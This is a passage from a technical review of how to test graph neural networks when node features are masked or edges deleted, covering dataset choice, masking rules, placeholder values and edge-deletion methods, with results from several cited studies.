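If nodes that are close in the graph have similar features and distant nodes have different ones, $\gamma$ is near 0 and the graph structure and features are redundant. A high value is harder to interpret because noise in either one can also produce it. On Peptides, one of the 13 datasets, random edges produced a higher $\gamma$ than the real ones.

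Coupette and colleagues left node classification for later work, but Ferrini and colleagues applied both measures to their four graphs and report that all passed. They count a complementarity score above 0.5 as satisfactory, and TADPOLE scored 0.64 even though they had built its edges from its features. A graph can therefore pass even when its edges and features are not independent sources of information. The separability statistic reaches 1 whenever two sets of scores do not overlap, whether they are one point apart or thirty, so a tester also needs the scores themselves.

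RINGS retrains the model on every version of the dataset, so its results describe the dataset. A frozen GNN may lose accuracy when a graph's edges are deleted, even if a retrained model would not need them, because the frozen weights were learned with the neighbours' contribution included.

### Baselines without edges or without features

*Adaptive Node Feature Selection for Graph Neural Networks* (Navarro, Azizpour and Segarra, 2026) reports similar comparisons for node classification, again with a newly trained model for each input. The table gives the accuracies in percent for PubMed and for Photo, a network of products sold on Amazon.

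| Model and input | PubMed | Photo |
|---|---|---|
| GNN, real features and edges | 88.85 | 94.04 |
| MLP, real features, no edges | 88.65 | 88.73 |
| GNN, random features, real edges | 76.23 | 89.92 |
| GNN, features shuffled among the nodes | 47.42 | 66.76 |
| GNN, real features, random edges | 67.07 | 30.52 |

On PubMed, the GNN beat the MLP, a baseline that does not use the graph, by only 0.2 points, less than the standard deviation of either score. A GNN with random features still reached 76 percent, so the edges carry information about the labels, but the features already supply nearly all of it. If a frozen GNN loses ten points on PubMed when edges are deleted, the loss comes from how that model uses edges, and an MLP would have avoided it.

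On Photo, a GNN that uses the edges scores 5.3 points higher than an MLP, so deleting edges can lower its score. A GNN retrained with every feature replaced by noise lost only 4.1 points, which leaves little room for differences between models that train with missing features, though a model frozen after training on the original features could lose far more.

Replacing node features with random ones gave much better results than shuffling them on both datasets. Navarro and colleagues attribute this to the large differences that shuffling creates between nodes of the same class. Zeros cannot be used for a retrained baseline, because Coupette and colleagues found that GNNs could not learn from them at all.

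Graph-free baselines also show that edges help prediction on the dense graphs of Ferrini and colleagues. With complete features, the GNN scored 0.983 on the synthetic graph and an MLP 0.752. On ELECTRIC, with half the values missing under a rule that depended on the labels, the GNN scored 0.850 and a method based on decision trees 0.627. In their tests the gap widened as more features went missing, presumably because neighbours made up for some of the missing information.

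### A selection procedure

These results suggest six checks before any test of a frozen model.

1. Find out what the features are and where the edges come from. Direct measurements and answers to questions can go missing one at a time, unlike the values in an embedding. Record the number of features and their sparsity before any rescaling. Also check whether one part of the data repeats the other. TADPOLE's edges come from its features, and one of ELECTRIC's five features, a measure of how central a node is, comes from its edges and so remains recoverable after masking.

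2. Train a graph-free baseline, usually an MLP, with the same training and test nodes. If the GNN is not clearly better, the dataset is a poor choice for comparing models under edge deletion. It can still serve as a control, to show how much a GNN loses by relying on edges it did not need.

3. Train the GNN again with the features removed, using random values or a unique code for each node, and state which. The gap between this score and the clean score shows how much the features add to the edges. A small gap means that masking tests may reveal only how badly a frozen model copes with unfamiliar input. Scores adjusted for such baselines make datasets easier to compare.

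4. Measure homophily, and include graphs at both ends of the scale. Heterophilous graphs need the graph-free baseline most. On Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, three small ones, Navarro and colleagues found that an MLP matched or beat the GNN.

5. Look at the whole distribution of neighbour counts instead of the average, because nodes with few neighbours are the first to become isolated. A graph that links every node to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, as TADPOLE does, may contain no such nodes, and then it cannot show what happens to them.

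6. Make sure the test set is large enough for the drop that matters. Suppose removal turns 6 percent of the test predictions from right to wrong and 2 percent from wrong to right, a drop of 4 points. If the nodes were independent, the standard error of that drop would be $0.28/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ test nodes. That is 0.9 points with 1,000 nodes but 3 points with 86, a fifth of AIR. Neighbouring nodes share inputs, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Retraining adds more variation on small graphs: on Cornell, the GNN's accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.8 points.

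## Choosing which features to mask and what to put in their place

After choosing a dataset, a tester still has to decide what unit to mask, how to select those units, and what placeholder to give the frozen model instead. The unit can be a single value, a whole column or all the features of a node. Many papers give little more than a percentage, which leaves most of these decisions unspecified.

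### What "50 percent masked" can mean

Suppose four air-quality stations stand in a line, with an edge between each station and the next. Each row of $X$ is a station, and the columns are temperature (°C), humidity (percent), wind speed (m/s) and ozone (µg/m³):

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}14&70&3&40\\16&65&5&60\\10&80&2&30\\20&55&6&90\end{pmatrix}$$

Each of these masks hides eight of the 16 values:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}?&70&3&?\\16&?&5&60\\?&?&2&?\\20&55&?&?\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{single values}}\qquad\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}14&?&3&?\\16&?&5&?\\10&?&2&?\\20&?&6&?\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{columns}}\qquad\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}?&?&?&?\\16&65&5&60\\?&?&?&?\\20&55&6&90\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{nodes}}$$

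If the tester picks the units at random, the chances of some important outcomes differ widely.

| Chance that | 8 random values | 2 random columns | 2 random nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a given station loses all its readings | 1/26 | 0 | 1/2 |
| a given station keeps all its readings | 1/26 | 0 | 1/2 |
| a given measurement disappears everywhere | 1/26 | 1/2 | 0 |

When a feature is masked for every node, no neighbour has the missing measurement. If a single node loses all its features, its neighbours may still have complete data, so the result depends on how well the model uses edges. A masking rate of "50 percent" may also refer to the share of nodes affected, not the share of values removed. If each station has four readings and half the stations lose only their ozone reading, 12.5 percent of the values are missing.

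Whether one masks single values or whole nodes matters on real data too. On Cora, a GNN that receives zeros for missing values had an F1 score of 0.826 when Ferrini and colleagues masked 90 percent of single values, but 0.661 when they masked all the features of 90 percent of the nodes. The first mask leaves a paper with about two of its 18 words on average, while the second leaves most papers with none.

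### Five rules for selecting values

A masking rule is called missing completely at random (MCAR) if the mask $M$ is independent of the features and labels, so that $P(M \mid X, Y) = P(M)$. It is called missing not at random (MNAR) if the mask depends on the hidden values or the labels. Ferrini and colleagues compare three MCAR rules and two MNAR rules.

**Uniform MCAR** hides each value independently with the same probability, $P(M_{ij}=1)=\mu$. It imitates scattered losses, such as data packets that fail to arrive.

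**Structural MCAR** makes one random choice per node and applies it to all the node's features:

$$M_{i1}=\dots=M_{id}=B_i, \qquad P(B_i=1)=\mu$$

This is what happens when a station loses power or a user leaves a profile empty.

**Label-dependent MCAR** hides values more often in columns that reveal more about the labels:

$$P(M_{ij}=1)=\rho\, I(X_{:,j};Y)$$

Here $I(X_{:,j};Y)$ is the mutual information between column $j$ and the labels, and $\rho$ scales the probabilities to reach the desired overall rate. The rule counts as MCAR because every value in a column has the same chance of going missing. It could represent a situation where a medical test is very informative but too expensive to give to every patient.

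The paper restricts $\rho$ to between 0 and 1, which cannot be right for all its experiments. An average column of Cora carries at most 0.098 bits about anything, so with $\rho \le 1$ the rule could hide no more than about 10 percent of the values, but the paper reports rates of up to 99 percent. A tester has to allow a larger $\rho$ and cap each probability at 1. For example, if four columns carry 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 bits, an overall rate of 50 percent requires $\rho = 2$ and hides 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent of their values. Above an overall rate of 62.5 percent, the first column is completely missing.

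**Feature-dependent MNAR** hides high values more often:

$$P(M_{ij}=1)=\mu^{\text{lo}}+(\mu^{\text{hi}}-\mu^{\text{lo}})\,\mathbf{1}[X_{ij}\ge q_j^{(\tau)}]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and the threshold $q_j^{(\tau)}$ is the $\tau$-quantile of column $j$. Values at or above the threshold go missing with probability $\mu^{\text{hi}}$, and lower values with the smaller probability $\mu^{\text{lo}}$. This models patients withholding abnormal results. A summary of *Why GNNs Look Robust to Missing Features* also gives the example of sensors whose failures correlate with environmental conditions.

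The formula doesn't fix $\tau$ or the gap between the two probabilities, so a test report should give $\tau$, $\mu^{\text{hi}}$ and $\mu^{\text{lo}}$. With $\tau = 0.75$ and an overall rate of 50 percent, one could choose $\mu^{\text{hi}} = 0.8$ and $\mu^{\text{lo}} = 0.4$. At an overall rate of 90 percent, $\mu^{\text{lo}}$ must be at least 0.87, so the rule becomes nearly uniform. It can also become uniform on word lists, because when most of a column is zero, the threshold is usually zero too and every value reaches it.

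**Class-dependent MNAR** hides the values that give a node's class away. For each class $c$, the tester trains a decision tree, a classifier made of yes-or-no questions about single features, to separate that class from all others. The conditions on the paths that lead to $c$ then determine what to hide:

$$P(M_{ij}=1\mid Y_i=c)=\mu^{\text{lo}}+(\mu^{\text{hi}}-\mu^{\text{lo}})\,\mathbf{1}[X_{ij}\text{ meets a condition for }c]$$

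If the tree recognises heavily polluted sites by humidity below 60 and ozone above 80, and the fourth station belongs to that class, its humidity of 55 and ozone of 90 are the readings most likely to go missing. Ferrini and colleagues give the example of heart patients who do not disclose that they smoke. Under this rule the gaps themselves contain information about the label, so the upper limit of the bound in the previous section, which guarantees that masking cannot add such information, no longer holds.

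### Gaps that spread along edges

These rules all ignore the edges, but a local power cut or network fault affects neighbouring nodes together. For such cases, Chialà, Ferrini and colleagues (2026) propose a mask called Recursive Transmission in *When Missingness Follows the Graph*. For an overall rate $\mu$, it works as follows.

1. Calculate the number of values to hide, $m=\lfloor \mu n d\rfloor$, and divide it as evenly as possible among the $d$ features, so that feature $j$ gets $m_j$.
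2. Pick one source node $s$ at random and start a region $C_j=\{s\}$ for every feature.
3. For each feature, look at the nodes just outside its region and count how many neighbours each has inside, $a_j(v)=|N(v)\cap C_j|$. Add the node with the highest count, breaking ties at random.
4. Repeat step 3 until the region has $m_j$ nodes, and hide feature $j$ at all of them.

In the line of four stations, a rate of 50 percent masks each feature in a region of two stations. If the source is the second station, each region also includes either the first or the third, which are tied. The second station loses all its readings, the first and third lose four between them, and the fourth loses none.

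The mask depends on the graph but not on features or labels, so it is still MCAR. Chialà and colleagues point out that the distinction between MCAR and MNAR concerns how missing values relate to the data, not how they relate to each other. On a homophilous graph, a connected region may contain mostly one class, so results can vary a lot with the source node.

They compared this mask with uniform masking on TADPOLE, the graph of patients at risk of Alzheimer's disease, again training the models on masked data. At masking rates up to 70 percent, a GNN that receives zeros in place of masked features had a similar or higher F1 score under Recursive Transmission than under uniform masking. At 90 percent, its score was 0.534 under Recursive Transmission and 0.723 under uniform masking. One likely reason is that uniform masking still leaves a patient and most of its neighbours with one or two of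 the 15 measurements each, while a patient deep inside a large connected gap has none, and neither do its neighbours. Methods that fill gaps from neighbouring nodes also did worse on average under Recursive Transmission.

Real gaps do cluster, though usually less than this. Chialà and colleagues measured how often both ends of an edge are missing at the same time, relative to what independent gaps would produce:

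$$HC=\frac{\sum_t h_t}{\sum_t p_t^2}$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of nodes with a missing value at time $t$, and $h_t$ is the share of edges with a missing value at both ends. A ratio of 1 means no clustering. Across times when some but not all nodes had missing values, the reported ratio was 4.03 for road-traffic sensors in the METR-LA dataset, 1.21 for solar-power output and 1.16 for air quality. Over all times, the traffic ratio was only 1.04, because many of the gaps came from outages of the entire network.

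By comparison, a compact region containing a share $p$ of the nodes has a ratio of roughly $1/p$, or about 4 if a quarter of the nodes are missing. About a quarter of the air-quality data was missing, so its gaps were much more scattered than Recursive Transmission would make them. The mask works best as a severe test of local outages, as its designers also describe it.

### How the rule changes the ranking

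To compare methods across the five rules, Ferrini and colleagues computed the area under the curve of F1 against the masking rate, which is roughly the average F1 over all rates. The table shows some of the results for the synthetic graph and ELECTRIC, the power-grid dataset. FairAC and GCNmf are specialised methods for missing features. FairAC uses attention over neighbours, and GCNmf uses a statistical model of the features.

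| Dataset and method | Uniform | Structural | Label-dependent | Feature-dependent | Class-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, GOODIE | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Synthetic, zeros | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Synthetic, zeros and flags | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRIC, FairAC | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ELECTRIC, GCNmf | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
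| ELECTRIC, zeros | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| ELECTRIC, zeros and flags | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

GOODIE was the best of ten methods on the synthetic graph under uniform masking and the worst under both missing-not-at-random (MNAR) rules. FairAC ranked first on ELECTRIC under uniform masking but fourth under the label-dependent rule.

For GOODIE, results under uniform masking do not predict results under the feature-dependent rule. Ferrini and colleagues draw this conclusion generally, but it is much less true of the other methods. On ELECTRIC, the same four methods perform best under both rules. For the GNN that receives zeros, the area with either MNAR rule was within 0.02 of the area with uniform masking on all four dense datasets. The label-dependent rule lowered the area by 0.06 to 0.19, although it is MCAR. Which columns go missing seems to affect a plain GNN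 more than whether the rule is MCAR or MNAR.

These models were again trained with the same gaps as in the test, so they could learn from the pattern. Frozen models may rank differently.

### Zeros, means and flags

In Cora, a feature value of 0 means that a word does not occur in a paper. Masking a feature with 0 therefore deletes the word if the value was 1 and changes nothing if it was already 0. The model cannot distinguish a masked word from an absent one, but its input still looks like an ordinary, shorter word list.

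If a masked physical measurement is set to zero, a frozen model processes the zero as a real reading. A wind speed of zero means calm weather, a temperature of zero means a cold day, and a voltage of zero in a power grid means a dead line. A humidity of zero almost never occurs outdoors. Part of the drop in performance may therefore come from the misleading or unusual input rather than the lost information.

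The meaning of zero also depends on scaling. Zero stands for a column's average if the tester has subtracted the mean, and for the lowest value if the columns run from 0 to 1, as in the anomaly-detection benchmark by Zhou and colleagues. Testers who report masking with zero should therefore state whether they scaled the features first.

The mean and the median usually give more plausible inputs. For the ozone column (40, 60, 30, 90) they are 55 and 50. If the highest reading is hidden, the mean of the visible readings is only 43, so a masking rule that depends on feature values can bias the placeholder as well. When testing a frozen model, it makes sense to calculate the placeholder from the clean training data, which the operator would have. On word lists the median is nearly always zero, and in the tests on Cora the median and zero placeholders gave identical scores up to a masking rate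 of 80 percent.

Among models trained with missing features, the choice of fill value made little difference on most of the dense datasets. Under uniform masking, the areas for zero, mean and median were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.74 on the synthetic graph and 0.64, 0.66 and 0.67 on ELECTRIC. These models could adapt to the fill value during training, but a frozen model cannot, so the choice may matter more for a frozen model.

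Another option is to add a flag for each feature that equals 1 if the value is missing and 0 otherwise. The input for node $i$ becomes $[x'_i \,;\, M_i]$, where $x'_i$ has zeros in place of the missing values. Ferrini and colleagues call this "zero-filling" rather than "zero-imputation", because the zeros are arbitrary and the model should learn to ignore them. With uniform masking on ELECTRIC, the flags raised the area from 0.64 to 0.80. The positions of the missing values carry no information about the labels in this case, so the flags presumably helped by letting the model distinguish missing values from real readings.

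Missing-value flags do not work for a model trained only on complete data. Every flag was zero during training, so its weights received no useful signal. They stay at their random starting values or shrink towards zero, depending on the training settings. Setting a flag to 1 in the test then has either an arbitrary effect or almost none. A fair test of flags requires training with some missing values, so it measures something different from the frozen-model test.

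### Unequal gaps in fraud detection

In the lending graph described earlier, fraudsters were less likely than normal borrowers to have complete profiles. Zhou and colleagues allow for such differences by defining separate missing rates for normal nodes, $\gamma_0$, and anomalous nodes, $\gamma_1$. If anomalies make up a share $a$ of the graph, the overall rate is

$$\gamma = (1-a)\gamma_0 + a\gamma_1$$

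Only 1.27 percent of the nodes in the lending graph are anomalies, so increasing $\gamma_1$ from 50 to 100 percent would raise the overall missing rate by 0.6 percentage points. An overall rate can therefore hide a large difference between the classes. The benchmark's results give a single missing rate per test, from 10 to 50 percent, and do not show what happens when the two classes have different rates.

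In one surprising result, a detector called AHFAN improved from 75.93 to 99.09 on Credit, a graph of 30,000 credit-card users, when half the values were missing and were replaced with means. The score is the percentage of anomalous-normal node pairs in which the detector ranks the anomalous node higher, so random ranking would score about 50. Zhou and colleagues suggest that losing features led models to make better use of the graph.

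A simpler explanation is that the placeholders reveal the labels. The benchmark fills each gap with the mean or median of the node's own category, which appears to mean normal or anomalous. If so, every filled value contains a clue to the node's label. MLPAE, a detector that uses no edges and so cannot have benefited from the graph, also improved on Credit, from 58.73 to 66.41 with medians. When the placeholder was the average of same-category neighbours, which varies from node to node and is harder to recognise, AHFAN reached only 78.49. Many scores on PubMed fell, so the pattern is not universal. Still, these figures are only weak evidence that missing features help, and a tester should never use the labels of test nodes to calculate placeholders.

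### Why Gaussian noise is a different test

Some robustness tests add a random number to every feature, $X' = X + \sigma\varepsilon$, where each entry of $\varepsilon$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *How Do Probabilistic Graphical Models and Graph Neural Networks Look at Network Data?* (Lapenna and De Bacco, 2025) uses separate experiments to test the effect of adding noise to features and the effect of changing which features are available. Its task is link prediction, but the distinction applies equally to node classification.

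When neighbours' features are averaged, noise increasingly cancels out as the number of neighbours grows, but masking with zero shrinks the expected mean however many neighbours there are. In the earlier example of four neighbours with values 1, 1, 1 and −1, adding noise with $\sigma = 1$ gives a mean that still has an expected value of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Masking half the values with zero lowers the expected value to 0.25.

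On word lists, even weak noise changes the features a lot because it alters every zero. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the expected squared distance between a Cora paper's old and new features is $1{,}433 \times 0.01 \approx 14$, while hiding half its 18 words gives a squared distance of 9. A model could therefore do badly in the noise test and well in the masking test. No value of $\sigma$ corresponds to "50 percent missing". Noise is the right test when features come from an imprecise or drifting sensor.

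### Matching the mask to the failure

The most informative test masks features using the unit and selection rule that best fit the expected failure, and replaces them with the placeholder that the deployed software would insert.

| Failure in deployment | Mask | What to report besides the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered transmission errors | Single values, uniform MCAR | Placeholder, and whether scaling came first |
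| A station loses power, or a user leaves a profile empty | All features of a node, structural MCAR | Share of nodes affected |
| A supplier stops providing one measurement | Whole column | Which column |
| An informative but expensive test is often skipped | Single values, label-dependent MCAR | Missing rate of each column |
| Sensors fail, or people withhold answers, at high values | Single values, feature-dependent MNAR | $\tau$, $\mu^{\text{hi}}$ and $\mu^{\text{lo}}$ |
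| People conceal answers that would reveal their class | Single values, class-dependent MNAR | The tree's conditions, $\mu^{\text{hi}}$ and $\mu^{\text{lo}}$ |
| A local power or network outage | Connected region, Recursive Transmission | Number of source nodes tried |
| Fraudsters leave more fields empty than other users | Separate rates for each class | $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$ |

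## Choosing which edges to delete and how to delete them

Deleting edges requires no placeholder, but "half the edges deleted" is still ambiguous. The result depends on how the software stores an edge, whether the model recomputes its weights after the deletion, and which edges the tester picks.

### Deleting both directions

Graph software usually stores an undirected edge as two directed entries, one for messages in each direction. Deleting each entry independently with probability $p$ leaves both with probability $(1-p)^2$ and exactly one with probability $2p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$, half the edges become one-way. Paired deletion uses one random draw per edge to keep or delete both entries, so it produces no one-way edges.

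| At a deletion rate of 0.5 | Entries deleted independently | Entries deleted in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Edges left intact | 25% | 50% |
| Edges left one-way | 50% | 0% |
| Edges gone | 25% | 50% |
| Chance that a node with four neighbours receives no messages | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Chance that it neither receives nor sends any | 1/256 | 1/16 |
| Chance that its features can reach a given neighbour and return | 1/4 | 1/2 |

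Each node receives the same number of messages on average under paired and independent deletion, so the choice makes no difference to a single layer that takes a plain sum or mean. It does matter with two layers, or in a GCN, whose weights depend on the degrees at both ends of an edge. One-way edges also make the GCN formula ambiguous, because it assumes one degree per node, but a node can now have different numbers of incoming and outgoing edges. Paired deletion is the better default. Independent deletion suits links that can fail in only one direction, such as a radio link where one transmitter is weak.

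Papers also count edges differently. *Learning on Incomplete Graphs* (Hassan and Arifuzzaman) lists 88,648 edges for PubMed, while *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) lists 44,324, exactly half. A budget of 1,000 edges is therefore twice as large a share of the graph under the smaller count, although a budget given as a percentage is unaffected.

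### Self-loops, isolated nodes and normalisation

Edge deletion should not remove self-loops. Removing one would leave a node's own features out of its update, which is closer to masking. The simplest safeguard is to delete edges from $A$ before the model adds $I$. Some datasets already contain self-loops, which the tester should exclude from both the deletion and the edge count.

Nodes that lose every edge should stay in the graph and count toward the score. If the tester dropped them, the clean and damaged scores would cover different nodes, and the damaged score would omit the nodes that had lost the most information. For an isolated node, GraphSAGE has to average an empty set of neighbours, and software normally returns a vector of zeros for that average.

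The model must then recompute degrees and edge weights from the damaged graph. Some GCN implementations can cache the normalised matrix after the first run to save time. If the model reuses the cached matrix, the deletion has no effect, so a performance drop of exactly zero at every deletion rate suggests a mistake in the code.

### Removing an edge or silencing its message

A tester could also leave an edge in the graph and set the message along it to zero. A plain average would still include that neighbour in the number it divides by, as it does a masked neighbour. In the earlier GCN example, deleting an edge raised each remaining neighbour's weight from 0.2 to 0.224, whereas zeroing the message would leave it at 0.2. Deletion also lowers the degree of the node at the other end of the edge, which changes the messages that node sends to its remaining neighbours.

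Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, prove that the two operations give identical outputs if every layer meets two conditions. Adding zero messages must not change the aggregate, and the coefficient on each surviving message must not depend on which other edges exist. GIN meets both. GCN and GAT violate the second, and plain averaging violates the first. In a layer that sums weighted messages, the first-layer difference at node $v$ is

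$$\Delta_v = \sum_{u\ \text{surviving}} \big(c'_{uv} - c_{uv}\big)\,\psi_{uv}$$

where $\psi_{uv}$ is the message from $u$, and $c_{uv}$ and $c'_{uv}$ are its coefficients before and after deletion. The deleted messages do not appear, since they contribute nothing in either case. A large change in the coefficients need not produce a large difference: shifts of 2 on messages of 1 and −1 cancel out.

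They tried every possible set of removals on a small graph with untrained models to show that the gap can be substantial. The largest difference in a model's raw output score was 0.605 for GCN, 0.715 for GATv2 (a revised GAT) and 0.410 for GraphSAGE with mean aggregation. It was zero for GIN and for GraphSAGE with sum aggregation.

In their main experiment, Di Mauro and colleagues studied explanations that rank edges by importance to a prediction. Researchers often check such a ranking by deleting the top edges and measuring how much the model's output changes. The experiment tested whether the result depends on what "deleting" means, both when building the ranking and when checking it. The rankings came from Integrated Gradients, which multiplies each edge by a gate and adds up the output's sensitivity to the gate as the gate goes from 0 to 1. Placing the gate before the model computes degrees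 or attention gives a structural ranking, and placing it on the finished message gives a message ranking.

They then tested each ranking under both operations, removing the top 10 to 50 percent of directed entries from frozen models. Let $F_{SM}$ be the area under the curve of output change when the ranking is structural and the test silences messages, and define the other three areas in the same way. The comparisons are

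$$C_S = F_{SS} - F_{MS}, \qquad C_M = F_{MM} - F_{SM}, \qquad D = C_S + C_M$$

If both $C_S$ and $C_M$ are positive, each ranking does better under the operation that produced it. A positive $D$ alone shows only that the comparison between rankings depends on the operation.

The study used nine graph-classification datasets: four synthetic, four of molecules and one of Reddit discussions. For each combination of dataset and architecture, Di Mauro and colleagues trained 40 models with two to five layers and tested each on up to 50 graphs. As the theory predicts, the two operations agreed to within 0.00001 on all nine GIN combinations. Of the 11 usable combinations with GCN or GATv2, $D$ was clearly positive in ten, and each ranking did better under its own operation in nine.

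| Dataset and model | $C_S$ | $C_M$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes (synthetic), GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 |
| BACE (molecules), GCN | 0.484 | 0.353 | 0.838 |
| BACE (molecules), GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.533 |
| Synth-Dist (synthetic), GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| BA-2Motifs (synthetic), GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |

The exception, BA-2Motifs, had a 95 percent interval for $D$ from −0.561 to 0.064. Removing both directions of each edge together made $D$ positive there too, at 0.332, so the storage question from the start of this section also affects the result. The pattern was weaker with GNNExplainer, another ranking method. The same ranking scored differently under the two operations in seven of the 11 combinations, but each ranking did better under its own operation in only four.

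These areas measure how much the score of one class changes after its most important edges are removed. They do not show how much *accuracy* would differ under random deletion, but they make it unsafe to assume that removing an edge and silencing it are interchangeable in a GCN or GAT. Removal is appropriate when the relation no longer exists in the graph, and silencing when a message fails to arrive but the receiver still divides by the old number of neighbours.

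### Rules for selecting edges

| Rule | Edges deleted | Possible cause in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Every edge with the same probability | Scattered link failures |
| Hub | Edges of the best-connected nodes | A major account closes |
| $k$-core | Edges outside the largest subgraph where every node has at least $k$ neighbours | Poor records of weakly connected nodes |
| Betweenness | Edges that lie on the most shortest paths | Loss of bridges between communities |
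| Class status | Only edges within classes, or only edges between them | Selective reporting of contacts |
| Local region | Edges in and around a connected group of nodes | A local outage |
| Adversarial | Edges whose loss does the most harm | Sabotage |

Deleting a hub's edges also harms its neighbours, since a node whose only neighbour is the hub becomes isolated. *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness* (2022), which tests node embeddings instead of GNNs, supports targeting such edges. With 20 percent of the edges deleted on CiteSeer, its most damaging deletion rule removed edges between well-connected and poorly connected nodes. Concentrated deletions also tend to change $A$ more in operator norm, which many mathematical bounds use. With the $k$-core rule, the tester chooses $k$ rather than the share of edges to delete, so two graphs with the same $k$ may lose very different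 shares of their edges.

Uniform deletion leaves homophily, the share $h$ of edges that join nodes of the same class, unchanged on average. If the tester instead deletes a share $r$ of all edges, taking them only from within classes, homophily falls to $(h-r)/(1-r)$. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives Cora's homophily as 0.81, so deleting half the edges this way would lower it to 0.62. Deleting only between-class edges raises homophily to $h/(1-r)$, but these make up just 19 percent of Cora's edges, so a sweep of between-class deletion cannot reach the higher rates of a uniform sweep.

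In *Attribute-guided Dynamic Prompt Learning for Graph Neural Networks*, Liang, Bai and Yang illustrate the loss of within-class edges with a computer scientist who also works with mathematicians. If the links to other computer scientists disappear, a model may classify this person as a mathematician. Both class rules need the true labels. That is acceptable for choosing which edges to delete, but a method meant to repair the graph could not use those labels.

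On a homophilous graph, many edges with high betweenness probably join different classes, so deleting them might do little harm or even help. But deleting them could badly hurt performance on a task that depends on distant nodes. The architecture may matter too. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021), attacks on a GCN tended to break up communities by deleting edges inside them or to merge communities by adding edges, while attacks on GIN deleted edges between communities.

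Deleting all the edges in a local region isolates far more nodes than deleting the same share of edges uniformly at random. If a compact region holds 10 percent of the nodes, deleting every edge that touches it isolates all of those nodes and removes slightly more than 10 percent of the graph's edges, assuming typical degrees. Under uniform deletion at 10 percent, a node with four neighbours has a 0.01 percent chance of isolation. If the same number of nodes are instead scattered at random, deleting all their edges removes about 19 percent of the graph's edges, because fewer edges have both ends among the affected nodes.

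### Studies that retrain on the reduced graph

Hassan and Arifuzzaman compared seven ways of removing edges from a graph on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, using GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT. They trained each model on the reduced graph, so their results measure how well a model can learn with fewer edges, not how much accuracy a frozen model loses when edges are deleted. Retention is accuracy on the reduced graph as a percentage of accuracy on the full graph.

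| Rule | Mean retention, all settings | Mean retention, at least 70% of edges deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each node's most similar neighbours | 94.63 | 83.33 |
| Spectral (preserve global structure) | 91.49 | 82.17 |
| Uniform | 90.42 | 81.97 |
| Delete the least similar pairs | 89.83 | 81.17 |
| Keep each node's best-connected neighbours | 87.59 | 82.53 |
| Hub | 84.07 | 81.45 |
| $k$-core | 82.69 | 76.46 |

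They conclude that keeping similar neighbours is the most robust rule, but the first column does not compare the rules at equal deletion rates. Uniform deletion removed from 0 to 100 percent of the edges, while the rules with a parameter $k$ used values from 1 to 10. Nodes in these graphs average only 2.7 to 4.5 neighbours, so keeping the ten most similar deletes almost no edges. Among runs that deleted at least 70 percent of the edges, six of the seven rules lie within about two points of each other. The exception is the $k$-core rule, perhaps because it removes weakly connected nodes first.

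With at least half the edges removed, retention averaged 84.5 percent for GCN, 84.2 percent for GAT and 80.3 percent for GraphSAGE. The ranking might be different for frozen models.

An older study, *Evaluating graph neural networks under graph sampling scenarios*, also trained its models on the reduced graphs. Its four sampling methods start at a random node and move outwards along edges, for instance by breadth-first search (all the nearest nodes first) or a random walk. The samples leave out nodes as well as edges. With samples from one type of random walk, a GCN's score on Cora fell from 78.6 on the complete graph to 72.8 with half the nodes and 63.5 with a tenth of them.

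The sample also changes which nodes the score covers. On CiteSeer, a GCN scored 73.5 when trained on a breadth-first sample of 30 percent of the nodes and 70.6 on the complete graph. The sample covers a compact region, which may contain papers that are easier to classify. The study's most relevant comparison for edge deletion kept the sampled nodes and restored all the edges between them, which improved performance in most cases.

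### Adversarial deletion as the worst case

For a frozen model and a budget of $b$ edges, the worst possible deletion solves

$$\max_{B}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^*}((1-B)\odot A,\,X),\,Y\big) \quad\text{with at most } b \text{ edges deleted}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error and $B$ marks the deleted edges, as before. Trying every set is rarely possible. One percent of the 5,069 edges in Cora's largest connected part is about 50 edges, and there are more than $10^{120}$ ways to choose them. An attack algorithm searches only some of these, so the damage it finds is a lower limit on the worst case.

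A weak search for edges to delete can make a model look robust. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, found that attacks guided by cross-entropy, a standard training loss, use much of their budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies. Their alternative losses could double an attack's strength. For undirected graphs, they treat each edge as a single decision and don't change self-loops, which also suits a test that only deletes edges.

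An exact answer is feasible when the budget is one edge. Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN, froze its weights and tried every change to one edge at each node in turn.

| Nodes whose prediction one change can flip | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion only | 14.26% | 13.77% |
| Addition only | 79.57% | 84.66% |
| Either | 79.57% | 84.66% |

Far more edges can be added to a graph than deleted from it. In a part of Cora with 2,485 nodes, a node with four neighbours has four edges to delete but 2,480 possible new ones. Deleting edges also keeps a plain average of the neighbours' features within the range of their original values, whereas adding a neighbour with very different features can move the average outside that range.

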